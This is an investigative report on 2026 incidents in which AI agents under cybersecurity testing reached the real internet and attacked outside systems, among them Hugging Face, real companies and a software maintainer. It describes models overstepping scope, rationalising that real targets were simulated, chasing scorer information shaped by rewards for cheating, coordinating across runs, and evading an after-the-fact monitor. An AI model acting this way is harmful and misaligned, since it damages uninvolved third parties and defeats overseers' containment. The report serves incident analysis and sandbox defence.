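When the AI model had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had judged it.

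The order of events supports METR's view. Agents could produce the right flags two days before the attack, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Stolen answers would have helped them little, but information about the scorer might have been useful. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

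The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

The agents' motive affects what would have prevented the attack. If they were only trying to get the answers, keeping the answers off the internet would have removed their reason to attack. If they were trying to satisfy a scorer they didn't understand, they might have attacked any system that seemed likely to hold information about the scorer.

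### A rare confluence or a warning?

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. A post OpenAI published the same day calls it a "warning shot" and evidence that today's models make loss of control possible, meaning people could become unable to direct or stop an AI system. The two descriptions are compatible, but the report makes a repeat seem much less likely than the post does.

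None of the three causes was rare. At least a fifth of the tests in the suite had not been solved by any model, and OpenAI admits that it's difficult to ensure that every training task is solvable. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent. Agents had started a message board in May and, within two days of losing it, started another. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models tended to create such boards.

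The three causes had occurred together before. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym shared what they learned on a message board and took over the package store. Less than two weeks later, after OpenAI had repaired the store, they did something similar.

The scale of the tests was more unusual. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, let some of them work for days and left out the protections it includes in its products. An ordinary customer's agent runs for less time, alongside fewer agents and with more supervision. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often such an agent would attack an outside company, but much stronger evidence about the danger of running many capable agents in a poorly monitored test.

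Whether this was a loss of control depends on how the term is defined. Hugging Face could still shut the agents out, and OpenAI could still stop its tests once it knew what was happening. METR found few signs that agents were trying to deceive people, and the agents' goal was only to pass a test. But for 11 days, from the agents' return to the internet until the alert on July 19, nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack. Less than three hours after the alert, while the tests were still running, agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised it.

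### What the investigation could not establish

METR's account depends heavily on AI analysis. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol read them and the investigators checked selected passages. The same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. For example, it didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description. METR found no evidence that the model had lied but could not rule it out.

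The investigators also could not experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They therefore could not rerun the tests without a message board, or with only solvable tasks, to find out which cause mattered most.

Another gap is the exact wording of the agents' instructions, which OpenAI did not publish, according to Forlini. Anthropic's Siren experiments showed that wording can greatly change how often models leave a sandbox. METR reports that the instructions clearly limited agents to the intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. That limit makes it hard to argue that the agents had permission to attack Hugging Face, and the warning may have encouraged their interest in the scorer.

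METR did not assess events after July 13, and it saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt. The public account of the May message board, the June alert and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster therefore relies on OpenAI and the advisers it hired. METR's agreement also excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. On July 28, OpenAI reported that its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few outside accounts during other tests, but that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

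## Incidents found by searching test and training records

After OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. On July 23 it began searching the records of its cybersecurity evaluations for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been offline. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It managed to contact two of the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

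The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the incidents took place in six of them. All six were capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular, an outside testing company, had built. Anthropic's prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew that machines in the exercises had a live connection. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

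The way out differed between exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 worked in a container with a direct internet connection. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise. An internal research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had their own internet access. As in the OpenAI case involving the package store, the agent got out through another machine it could reach.

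### How the models reacted to real targets

In four runs, Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target and came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but attacked it anyway, assuming that anything it could reach under that name belonged to the exercise. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded all users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded.

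Mythos 5 planned to plant malicious software on its fictional target by publishing a package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It later decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026 and it did not recognise the genuine authorities that certified the websites' identities. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and took hundreds of actions looking for an email provider, a phone number and money to pay for one.

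PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that deliberately test new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database. Mythos 5 mistook the firms' scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

The internal research model lost its target partway through because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a sealed copy. It then assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Much later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

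In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It considered the models' mistake arguably reasonable because it had told them they were offline. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

### A fourth incident and a much larger search

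In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. One of them, from January, contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model determined that the task was now impossible and tried eight times to end it, but the command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness.

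Between these attempts, the model kept looking for another way to reach the flag. It entered a third party's machine, changed the settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The model raised the possibility that the machine was unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning passages. The run ended when the model used up its tokens.

Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

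### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In its September assessment, Anthropic still blames the misconfiguration but adds two faults in the models. These are biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also acknowledges that in July it relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence that the model believed it.

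To test that assumption, the researchers took the tool results Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in only three cases, or 1%. In its reasoning, it treated the results as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not consider whether the system was real in 27%.

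The copies had to answer a question that Mythos 5 had been free to ignore, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But this can't explain the 72% of cases in which Mythos 5 took a position. If the percentages refer to the same set of results, the copies and the original must have disagreed outright about at least half of them. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but something about the preceding hours of work led it to interpret that evidence differently.

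The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%, and by the time it published the package, it was close to zero. Mythos 5 had meanwhile gained more evidence that the internet was real, so an honest weighing of the evidence should have made it acknowledge the possibility more often.

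The most important experiments tested whether Mythos 5 would have acted differently if it had understood the situation better. The researchers edited the transcript shortly before a harmful step and ran the model again from there, a method called resampling.

| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
| --- | --- |
| Signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
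| A plain statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, immediately before its next action | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |

The explanation given in July implies that a model should hold back more often as evidence grows that its targets are real. Mythos 5 did so only when the evidence left no room for doubt. Tests with scope reminders suggest part of the reason. The model never stopped without a reminder, and a reminder lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum led the model to disregard evidence it would otherwise have taken seriously.

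Reruns also suggested that the internal research model's decision to stop, the encouraging part of the July report, may have been lucky. When the researchers resumed its transcript at the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. But when its instructions included a way to end a broken task without penalty, it always used that option within four turns of losing its target.

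More evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, because the model had already identified it as real. A notice that access was not permitted cut how often the model interacted with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had granted it, it always answered that nobody had.

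These experiments are limited because the researchers resumed each run in the middle, so the models may have been continuing a pattern already in the transcript. Another Claude model also invented the responses to the models' actions. Separately, Anthropic used tools meant to read a model's internal state. In 19% of the cases where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools found an internal signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

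### Faulty environment or faulty model

None of these models would have reached a real company without the open connection, but another model in the same position might not have attacked one. When the researchers resumed Mythos 5's transcript at the point where it chose its plan, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always declined to take the next step, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of reruns. No model was reliable throughout. Opus 5 almost always continued from the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours.

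In a simulated exercise that was impossible to solve within its stated scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour, so the difference between the models is more informative than the rates themselves. The models took these actions only after correctly describing some part of the situation as fake.

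Anthropic searched its training records for a cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was not real. Flaws in some of these tasks had made the intended solution unavailable. Because so much training takes place in simulations, a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

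Anthropic now regrets leaving a set of training tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5. The tasks contained a genuine obstacle, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. When it later trained a version with more of these tasks, the average severity of biased reasoning was 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

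OpenAI traced much of the attack on Hugging Face to rewards for cheating during training, but it lacked a comparison to test this explanation. Anthropic made such a comparison in another experiment, using a simplified simulation of the attack. None of the eight Anthropic production models tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, while a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's explanation, although it comes from another company's model and a much easier attack.

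According to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular has emphasised the test environment, saying that more capable models need "more carefully controlled" testing, and plans to publish a white paper. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing recent disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations.

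Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement, announced in September, was initially for eight weeks. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review covered a different document, the risk report, and its reviewers had no other evidence. The revised diagnosis of the four incidents still rests on Anthropic's own analysis.

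### The UK institute's agents

On July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

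AISI had given the agents internet access. In the most serious run, an agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code and tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

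In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agents to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within its intended scope. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI's researchers then ran their own version of the resampling experiment, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). During a long run, a harness periodically replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers edited this summary just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, adding that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and simulated everything that followed.

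After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked in every rerun, even after 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. Six of the seven models the researchers report on often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Asking a model whether an action is acceptable is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take that action during a long task.

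Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than any other model for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often. The other models may also have suspected a simulation, which makes the exact rates uncertain. AISI and Anthropic shared findings as they worked, but AISI studied a different incident with its own tests and found the same mismatch between what Mythos 5 said and what it did.

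The two organisations agree that models would still need containment even if they behaved better. AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which found a way out, from those in Anthropic's and Meta's tests, which had internet access by accident. He sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure. Alibaba researchers reported that an agent in training had begun mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers without being instructed to.

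### Were these escapes?

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* states that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". Anthropic likewise said in July that none of its models had deliberately tried to escape. Both statements fit the evidence about the models' aims. The models attacked real companies to get the flag, and none of them exploited a flaw to reach the internet.

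A sandbox exists to limit what a model can reach, whatever the model is trying to do. Anthropic meant its models to have no internet access, so all four incidents were escapes by the definition used here. Whether a model broke a barrier or used an open connection matters more for the repair, because a flaw has to be patched, while preventing an open connection requires someone to check before the run starts that the environment matches its description.

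AISI had allowed its agents to access the internet, so their doing so was not an escape. The messages between agents are harder to classify. If AISI meant to keep its runs independent, the agents that picked up another run's accounts crossed a limit, much as OpenAI's agents did when they left notes in the package store.

Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real website, and Mythos 5 went ahead about as often when signs of a real system led it to acknowledge that its target might be real. The Next Web also writes that the model believed what its environment falsely indicated, which is too simple for at least these two models.

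### What a search of records can count

A search can show how often an event occurred in a known set of records, but the rate depends heavily on what the set contains. Anthropic's first search found an attack on a real organisation in about one run in 23,500, while AISI's found an unsanctioned action in one run in 12. AISI had given every agent internet access, whereas many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working route to a real target. The models and tasks also differed, and AISI counted less serious actions. Dividing Anthropic's seven known runs by 481 million transcripts would give a tiny rate that is almost useless for estimating the risk, because so many of those transcripts come from work with no connection to the outside world.

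A search can also miss incidents. Anthropic overlooked the January incident because its search had not included the right transcripts, and it discovered the omission only while preparing material for someone else. The wider search found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but it doesn't show how well the method would find an incident that looked different. The search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", but there may have been milder ones.

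Reviewers can also misjudge the records they read. Anthropic tested an AI monitor it uses to review records after the fact, and found that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

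## Why designers underestimate what can be exploited

The people who built these games, hypervisors and test environments were mostly skilled, and some were security specialists, but they still left openings that others later found. Some evidence supports each of five explanations. Most of that evidence comes from ordinary software projects, students and managers, so applying it to the designers of AI sandboxes takes some guesswork.

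### Functions are easier to list than states

Designers can test a system against a list of things it should do, but nobody has a list of the states it might reach by accident. The programmers of *Super Mario World* could check that Yoshi ate the right objects, but had little reason to ask what would happen if he held one he could never eat.

Security engineers try to fill this gap with threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker could do to a design. In STRIDE, a widely taught method from Microsoft, analysts draw a diagram of the system's parts and the data that flows between them. For each element, they then work through checklists for six kinds of threat, such as impersonating a user, altering data or gaining extra privileges.

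In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how many threats people find using STRIDE. In the main part of the study, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed a newspaper publishing system, and two experts compared their reports with the threats on STRIDE's checklists that applied to the system. On average, the teams found 21.1 threats and missed 38.7. Totals ranged from 8 to 53, and the team that found 53 also listed 15 that were wrong. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

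Professionals might do better than students. The experts also counted a threat as missed only if it was on the checklists, so the result shows that people overlook dangers someone has already written down for them. Missing a danger that was on nobody's list, such as agents passing notes through folder names, would not have counted against the teams.

A long list of threats can also be shallow. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares two teams in an industrial case study. The team using STRIDE documented 27 threats, and the team using a variant meant to narrow the analysis documented 13. None were wrong, but 15 of the 27 were not detailed enough to identify an attack or a weakness.

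### Old parts stay connected

The VENOM vulnerability was in an emulated floppy drive that hardly anyone used. Removing an old part takes work and may upset customers who still depend on it. Leaving it in place has no visible downside, but attackers can still reach any flaw in it.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated how long flaws last in 11 large open-source projects. They collected 5,914 flaws whose repairs they could find. Developers rarely record when a flaw first appeared, so the researchers looked up when someone had last changed the lines each repair removed, or the lines next to those it added. They averaged these dates, giving more weight to changes that accounted for more of the lines.

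The researchers checked the method against 1,171 flaws whose origin was known. An estimate for a single flaw could easily be off by two years, but most of the errors cancelled out, and the average estimate was only about four months too long. The table gives the results for some of the projects, converted from days.

| Project | What it is | Average lifetime of a flaw | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
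| Chromium | The code behind Google's Chrome browser | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Linux kernel | The core that containers share | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| QEMU | The program that imitates a virtual machine's devices | 4.8 years | 4.3 years |
| OpenSSL | An encryption library | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| tcpdump | A tool for inspecting network traffic | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All flaws in the 11 projects | | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

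These averages cover only flaws that people found and fixed, so they can't show how long the undiscovered ones will last.

The flaws' lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution up to about eleven and a half years, so the chance that someone fixes a flaw in the coming year doesn't depend on its age. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, that chance is a little over one in five, whether the flaw is new or ten years old. A component's long history without a known problem is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

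Flaws also get older as the code ages. In the Linux kernel, the average age of a flaw when it was fixed rose by about 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant improvement from fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. Their data predate AI agents that can find hundreds of kernel flaws in one search, and such agents may shorten the lifetimes of flaws considerably.

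These findings do not prove that designers forget to remove old parts, because the researchers did not separate unused components from those in heavy use. They also found that flawed code does not last as long as other code, and that in some projects the gap is widening, which may be a sign of maturity. Many flaws also come from recent work. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, developers with heavy workloads make most of the changes that contribute to flaws, often during maintenance. OpenAI's package store was also in current use, and it came with abilities beyond that use.

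### Reviewers check one part at a time

STRIDE examines a system's components separately, but many escapes depend on how components work together. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) reports that some student teams in 2021 and early 2023 proposed protections for individual components but not for threats that arise when components interact, though students in autumn 2023 did discuss interactions.

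The number of combinations discourages anyone from checking them all. The largest diagram in the main part of the STRIDE study had 26 elements, and Scandariato and colleagues estimated that one analyst would need up to 26 working days to cover the threats to each element separately. Those 26 elements form 325 pairs and 2,600 groups of three.

Even a single flaw can result from several changes. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, which covers 3,663 vulnerabilities, reports an average of four or more changes per vulnerability, so a reviewer could approve each change without seeing anything wrong. OpenAI similarly warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, and that agents can combine weaknesses into a route that is not apparent when people assess each one separately.

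Researchers who study industrial accidents disagree about whether people can prevent them. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* summarises the dispute. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked, because small errors spread. Other researchers, who study organisations that run dangerous systems safely, argue that vigilance and early intervention can prevent accidents.

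Some escapes depend on a single flaw rather than a combination. In some of Anthropic's runs, the container had a direct internet connection, which a reviewer would have found by testing the container alone.

### Attackers keep trying

A designer who would give up on an attack after an afternoon may wrongly assume that others would too. Fortune (2026) reports that in the July intrusion, which Hugging Face analyzed, the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed but which together gradually opened a path.

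Suppose an attack works once in 10,000 tries. Someone who stops after 20 tries has a 0.2% chance of success, while someone who makes 17,600 has about an 83% chance. Real attempts aren't independent like this, since attackers learn from failures and some attacks can never work. Still, a low chance of success per try is a poor reason to leave a weakness alone, because an attacker may try thousands of times.

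Designers may not think much about the attacker. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations. One had noticed that many people don't discuss who might attack them. Staff who respond to real attacks could tell them, but rarely have time to attend threat-modelling sessions.

This is the least tested of the five explanations. The interviews are suggestive, but they don't measure how long designers expect an attacker to persist. Persistence is also dangerous only with skill, and the student teams that spent longer on their analysis didn't find more threats than the others. But an AI agent can now have both persistence and skill, and OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that an attacker has a human's limited attention.

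### Small warnings become normal

A near miss is an event that could have ended badly but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

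In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. They felt safer, even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) highlights later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate future danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

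The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for a related pattern, in which an organisation that gets away with relaxing its safety rules begins to treat the relaxed rules as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay in which Johann Rehberger applied this idea to AI seven months before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after the June alert looks like an example, but people may instead have taken the warning seriously and failed to pass it to anyone who could act on it. One of the Dutch specialists thought that assuming another team would deal with a problem was a bigger risk than inconsistent diagrams. It can also be reasonable to worry less after many harmless alerts, if someone has checked that they were harmless, but OpenAI's responders had found that the June alert was not.

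### Advice from 1975

Designers have had good advice on most of this for half a century. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule allows it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: don't depend on keeping the design secret.
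- Separation of privilege: require two parties to approve a dangerous action.
- Least privilege: give each program only the powers its job needs.
- Least common mechanism: share as little as possible between users.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy to use correctly.

Lists of forbidden commands violate the principle of fail-safe defaults, and a package store that every agent shares violates the principle of least common mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished confinement from "complete isolation", in which no information or control can pass between compartments. A sandbox with a shared, writable store is not completely isolated, even if its operator says it is.

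According to a passage from the paper reproduced in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, even systems designed for security had flaws that let people get around the restrictions, and nobody had a complete method for keeping such flaws out of large systems. The principles came from experience and were meant to help until such a method existed.

Designers don't follow them partly because of the work involved. The Dutch organisations generally made a threat model once and seldom updated it. Their security teams were busy with a backlog of applications already in use, where serious design faults are hardest to correct. One specialist complained that "the documentation we get is almost never up-to-date". Development teams had other work to do, and they usually decided for themselves whether to act on the results. Yet one threat model, made while an organisation was buying software, later prevented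 a ransomware attack. Verreydt and colleagues found their interviewees through a government security agency, so less security-minded organisations may do even less.

Restrictions also get in the way of work. OpenAI says that some of its tasks needed web browsing or software packages, and that its controls "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding of the threat at the time. The principles can also conflict with one another. For example, economy of mechanism can conflict with least common mechanism, because one shared store is simpler to maintain than thousands of separate ones.

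Tests of AI agents add a difficulty that Saltzer and Schroeder did not face. An agent can't show its full ability without realistic tools, and evaluators who want to measure that ability also remove its safeguards. They therefore have the strongest reasons to loosen restrictions on the models most able to exploit the gaps. But a realistic test needs only working packages and doesn't require a package store with its own internet connection, so the need for realism justifies only some of OpenAI's choices.

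### Foreseeing an ability and acting on the forecast

The day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone. Expert assessments and several independent benchmarks had already indicated that leading models could carry out this kind of attack with their safeguards switched off, although the exact details would have been hard to predict.

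Both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over the whole network in AISI's realistic simulations of a company network, a task AISI estimated would take human experts several working days. The testing company Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Many of the tests also required a model to combine several exploits, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

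Epoch AI chose its evidence after it knew the outcome, but the test results predated it. A stronger objection is that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the previous trend on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, so someone who had extended that trend would have underestimated them. A forecaster needed results from the new models, and OpenAI was in a better position than almost anyone to have them.

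Epoch AI mainly argues about whether a model can attack a company, which is a different question from whether we should expect it to. But it also mentions a case in which AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking challenge, and the model tried to get into the test infrastructure and set off a security alert. This was only one case, but the same combination of an impossible task and an improvised way out later appeared at OpenAI.

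OpenAI's failure was therefore only partly a failure of foresight. It could not have identified the unknown flaws in its package store in advance. But it was running ExploitGym because it thought its models might be able to exploit real software, and it did not build the sandbox on the assumption that they could. By late June, it no longer had to predict this, because its staff had seen agents using the store to reach other systems. Better benchmarks can show an organisation what its models can do, but they help little if it doesn't respond to the results by changing its sandbox or stopping a test.

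### The case for the designers

Any collection of escapes makes designers look careless, because it leaves out the sandboxes that held. The cloud providers' record suggests that a well-maintained virtual machine nearly always contains an ordinary program, as designers expect. That record is weaker evidence about whether it would contain an agent looking for a way out.

Flaws also look more obvious once someone has explained them. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles about it. Safety experts have long complained that this bias leads accident investigators to overlook how complicated a situation was at the time.

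*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) measured hindsight bias in 90 people. Participants read about situations with two possible outcomes, such as an attempt to weaken a hurricane with a chemical, and estimated how likely each outcome was. People who had not learned the outcome gave the one that occurred an average probability of 49.83%. People who had learned it gave 58.85%, although the researchers had told them to ignore it. When the same people answered again without the outcome on the page, their average fell to 49.22%.

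A shift of nine percentage points is modest and would not make an unforeseeable attack look inevitable. The second answers suggest that investigators can correct for some of it by judging the design again while setting the outcome aside. The bias also does not always appear. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning the outcome, though their memories of their own predictions still shifted towards the outcome.

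People also judge a decision by its result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment, reports that when a decision turned out well, people saw it as closer to what others would have done. If the July tests had ended without an intrusion, many people might have called OpenAI's early July repair of the store a sensible compromise.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. This defence is fair for the unknown flaws in the store but much weaker for the June alert, because the responders understood at the time what the agents were doing.

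Finally, accepting some risk can be rational. The diagrams in the main part of the STRIDE study averaged 214 possible threats each, and no organisation can remove every such threat from every system. If a flaw would cost $10,000 to remove and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 million in damage, the expected loss is only $1,000, so the money is better spent elsewhere. Video game makers had even less reason to worry, since a player who took over a console harmed nobody.

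This reasoning works only if the estimated probability is realistic, and all five explanations give reasons to expect it to be too low. It also requires that whoever accepts the risk suffers the damage. OpenAI chose the restrictions on its tests, but the servers broken into belonged to Hugging Face, which had no say in them. The three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked in its first set of incidents were in the same position.

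The assumptions that failed were often narrow and easy to take for granted:

| Field | Case | Assumption that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | Dullien's linked-list program | A stored pointer always leads to the start of a record |
| Video games | *Super Mario World* | Yoshi can hold only objects that he can eat |
| Virtual machines | VENOM | Every command to the floppy controller resets its buffer |
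| Agent tools | Cursor's hooks | A project's settings are data, not commands from the agent |
| Controlled tests | o1-preview | The model can reach only the computer it is meant to attack |
| Incidents of 2026 | OpenAI's package store | Agents can use a download service only for downloads |

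## Which containment measures have evidence behind them

No operator can check every assumption behind a sandbox, so most combine several measures that fail in different ways. The table grades the evidence for each measure. "Measured" means researchers compared agents' behaviour with and without the measure, or tried it on records of a real attack. "Inferred" means an incident happened where the measure was missing or incomplete. "Customary" means security engineers recommend it from general experience.

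| Measure | Failure it addresses | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer reachable services | An agent gets out through something it may contact | Inferred |
| Two independent layers that refuse outbound access | One wrong setting puts the sandbox online | Customary |
| No shared credentials or writable stores | Agents in separate runs help one another | Inferred |
| Virtual machines instead of containers for risky code | One kernel flaw opens the host | Inferred |
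| Isolation tested before each run | The operator believes an open path is closed | Inferred |
| Live monitoring with authority to stop a run | An escape goes on unnoticed, or staff notice and wait | Measured on past incidents |
| No unsolvable tasks | An agent looks for a solution elsewhere | Inferred |
| Accurate instructions about scope | An agent treats outside systems as part of its task | Measured |

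A measure can work well and still get a low grade because it is hard to test. Researchers can easily test an instruction by changing a sentence and rerunning the model. Testing how much a firewall helps would require connecting half of a group of attacking agents to the real internet without one, which would be unsafe.

### Fewer services to reach

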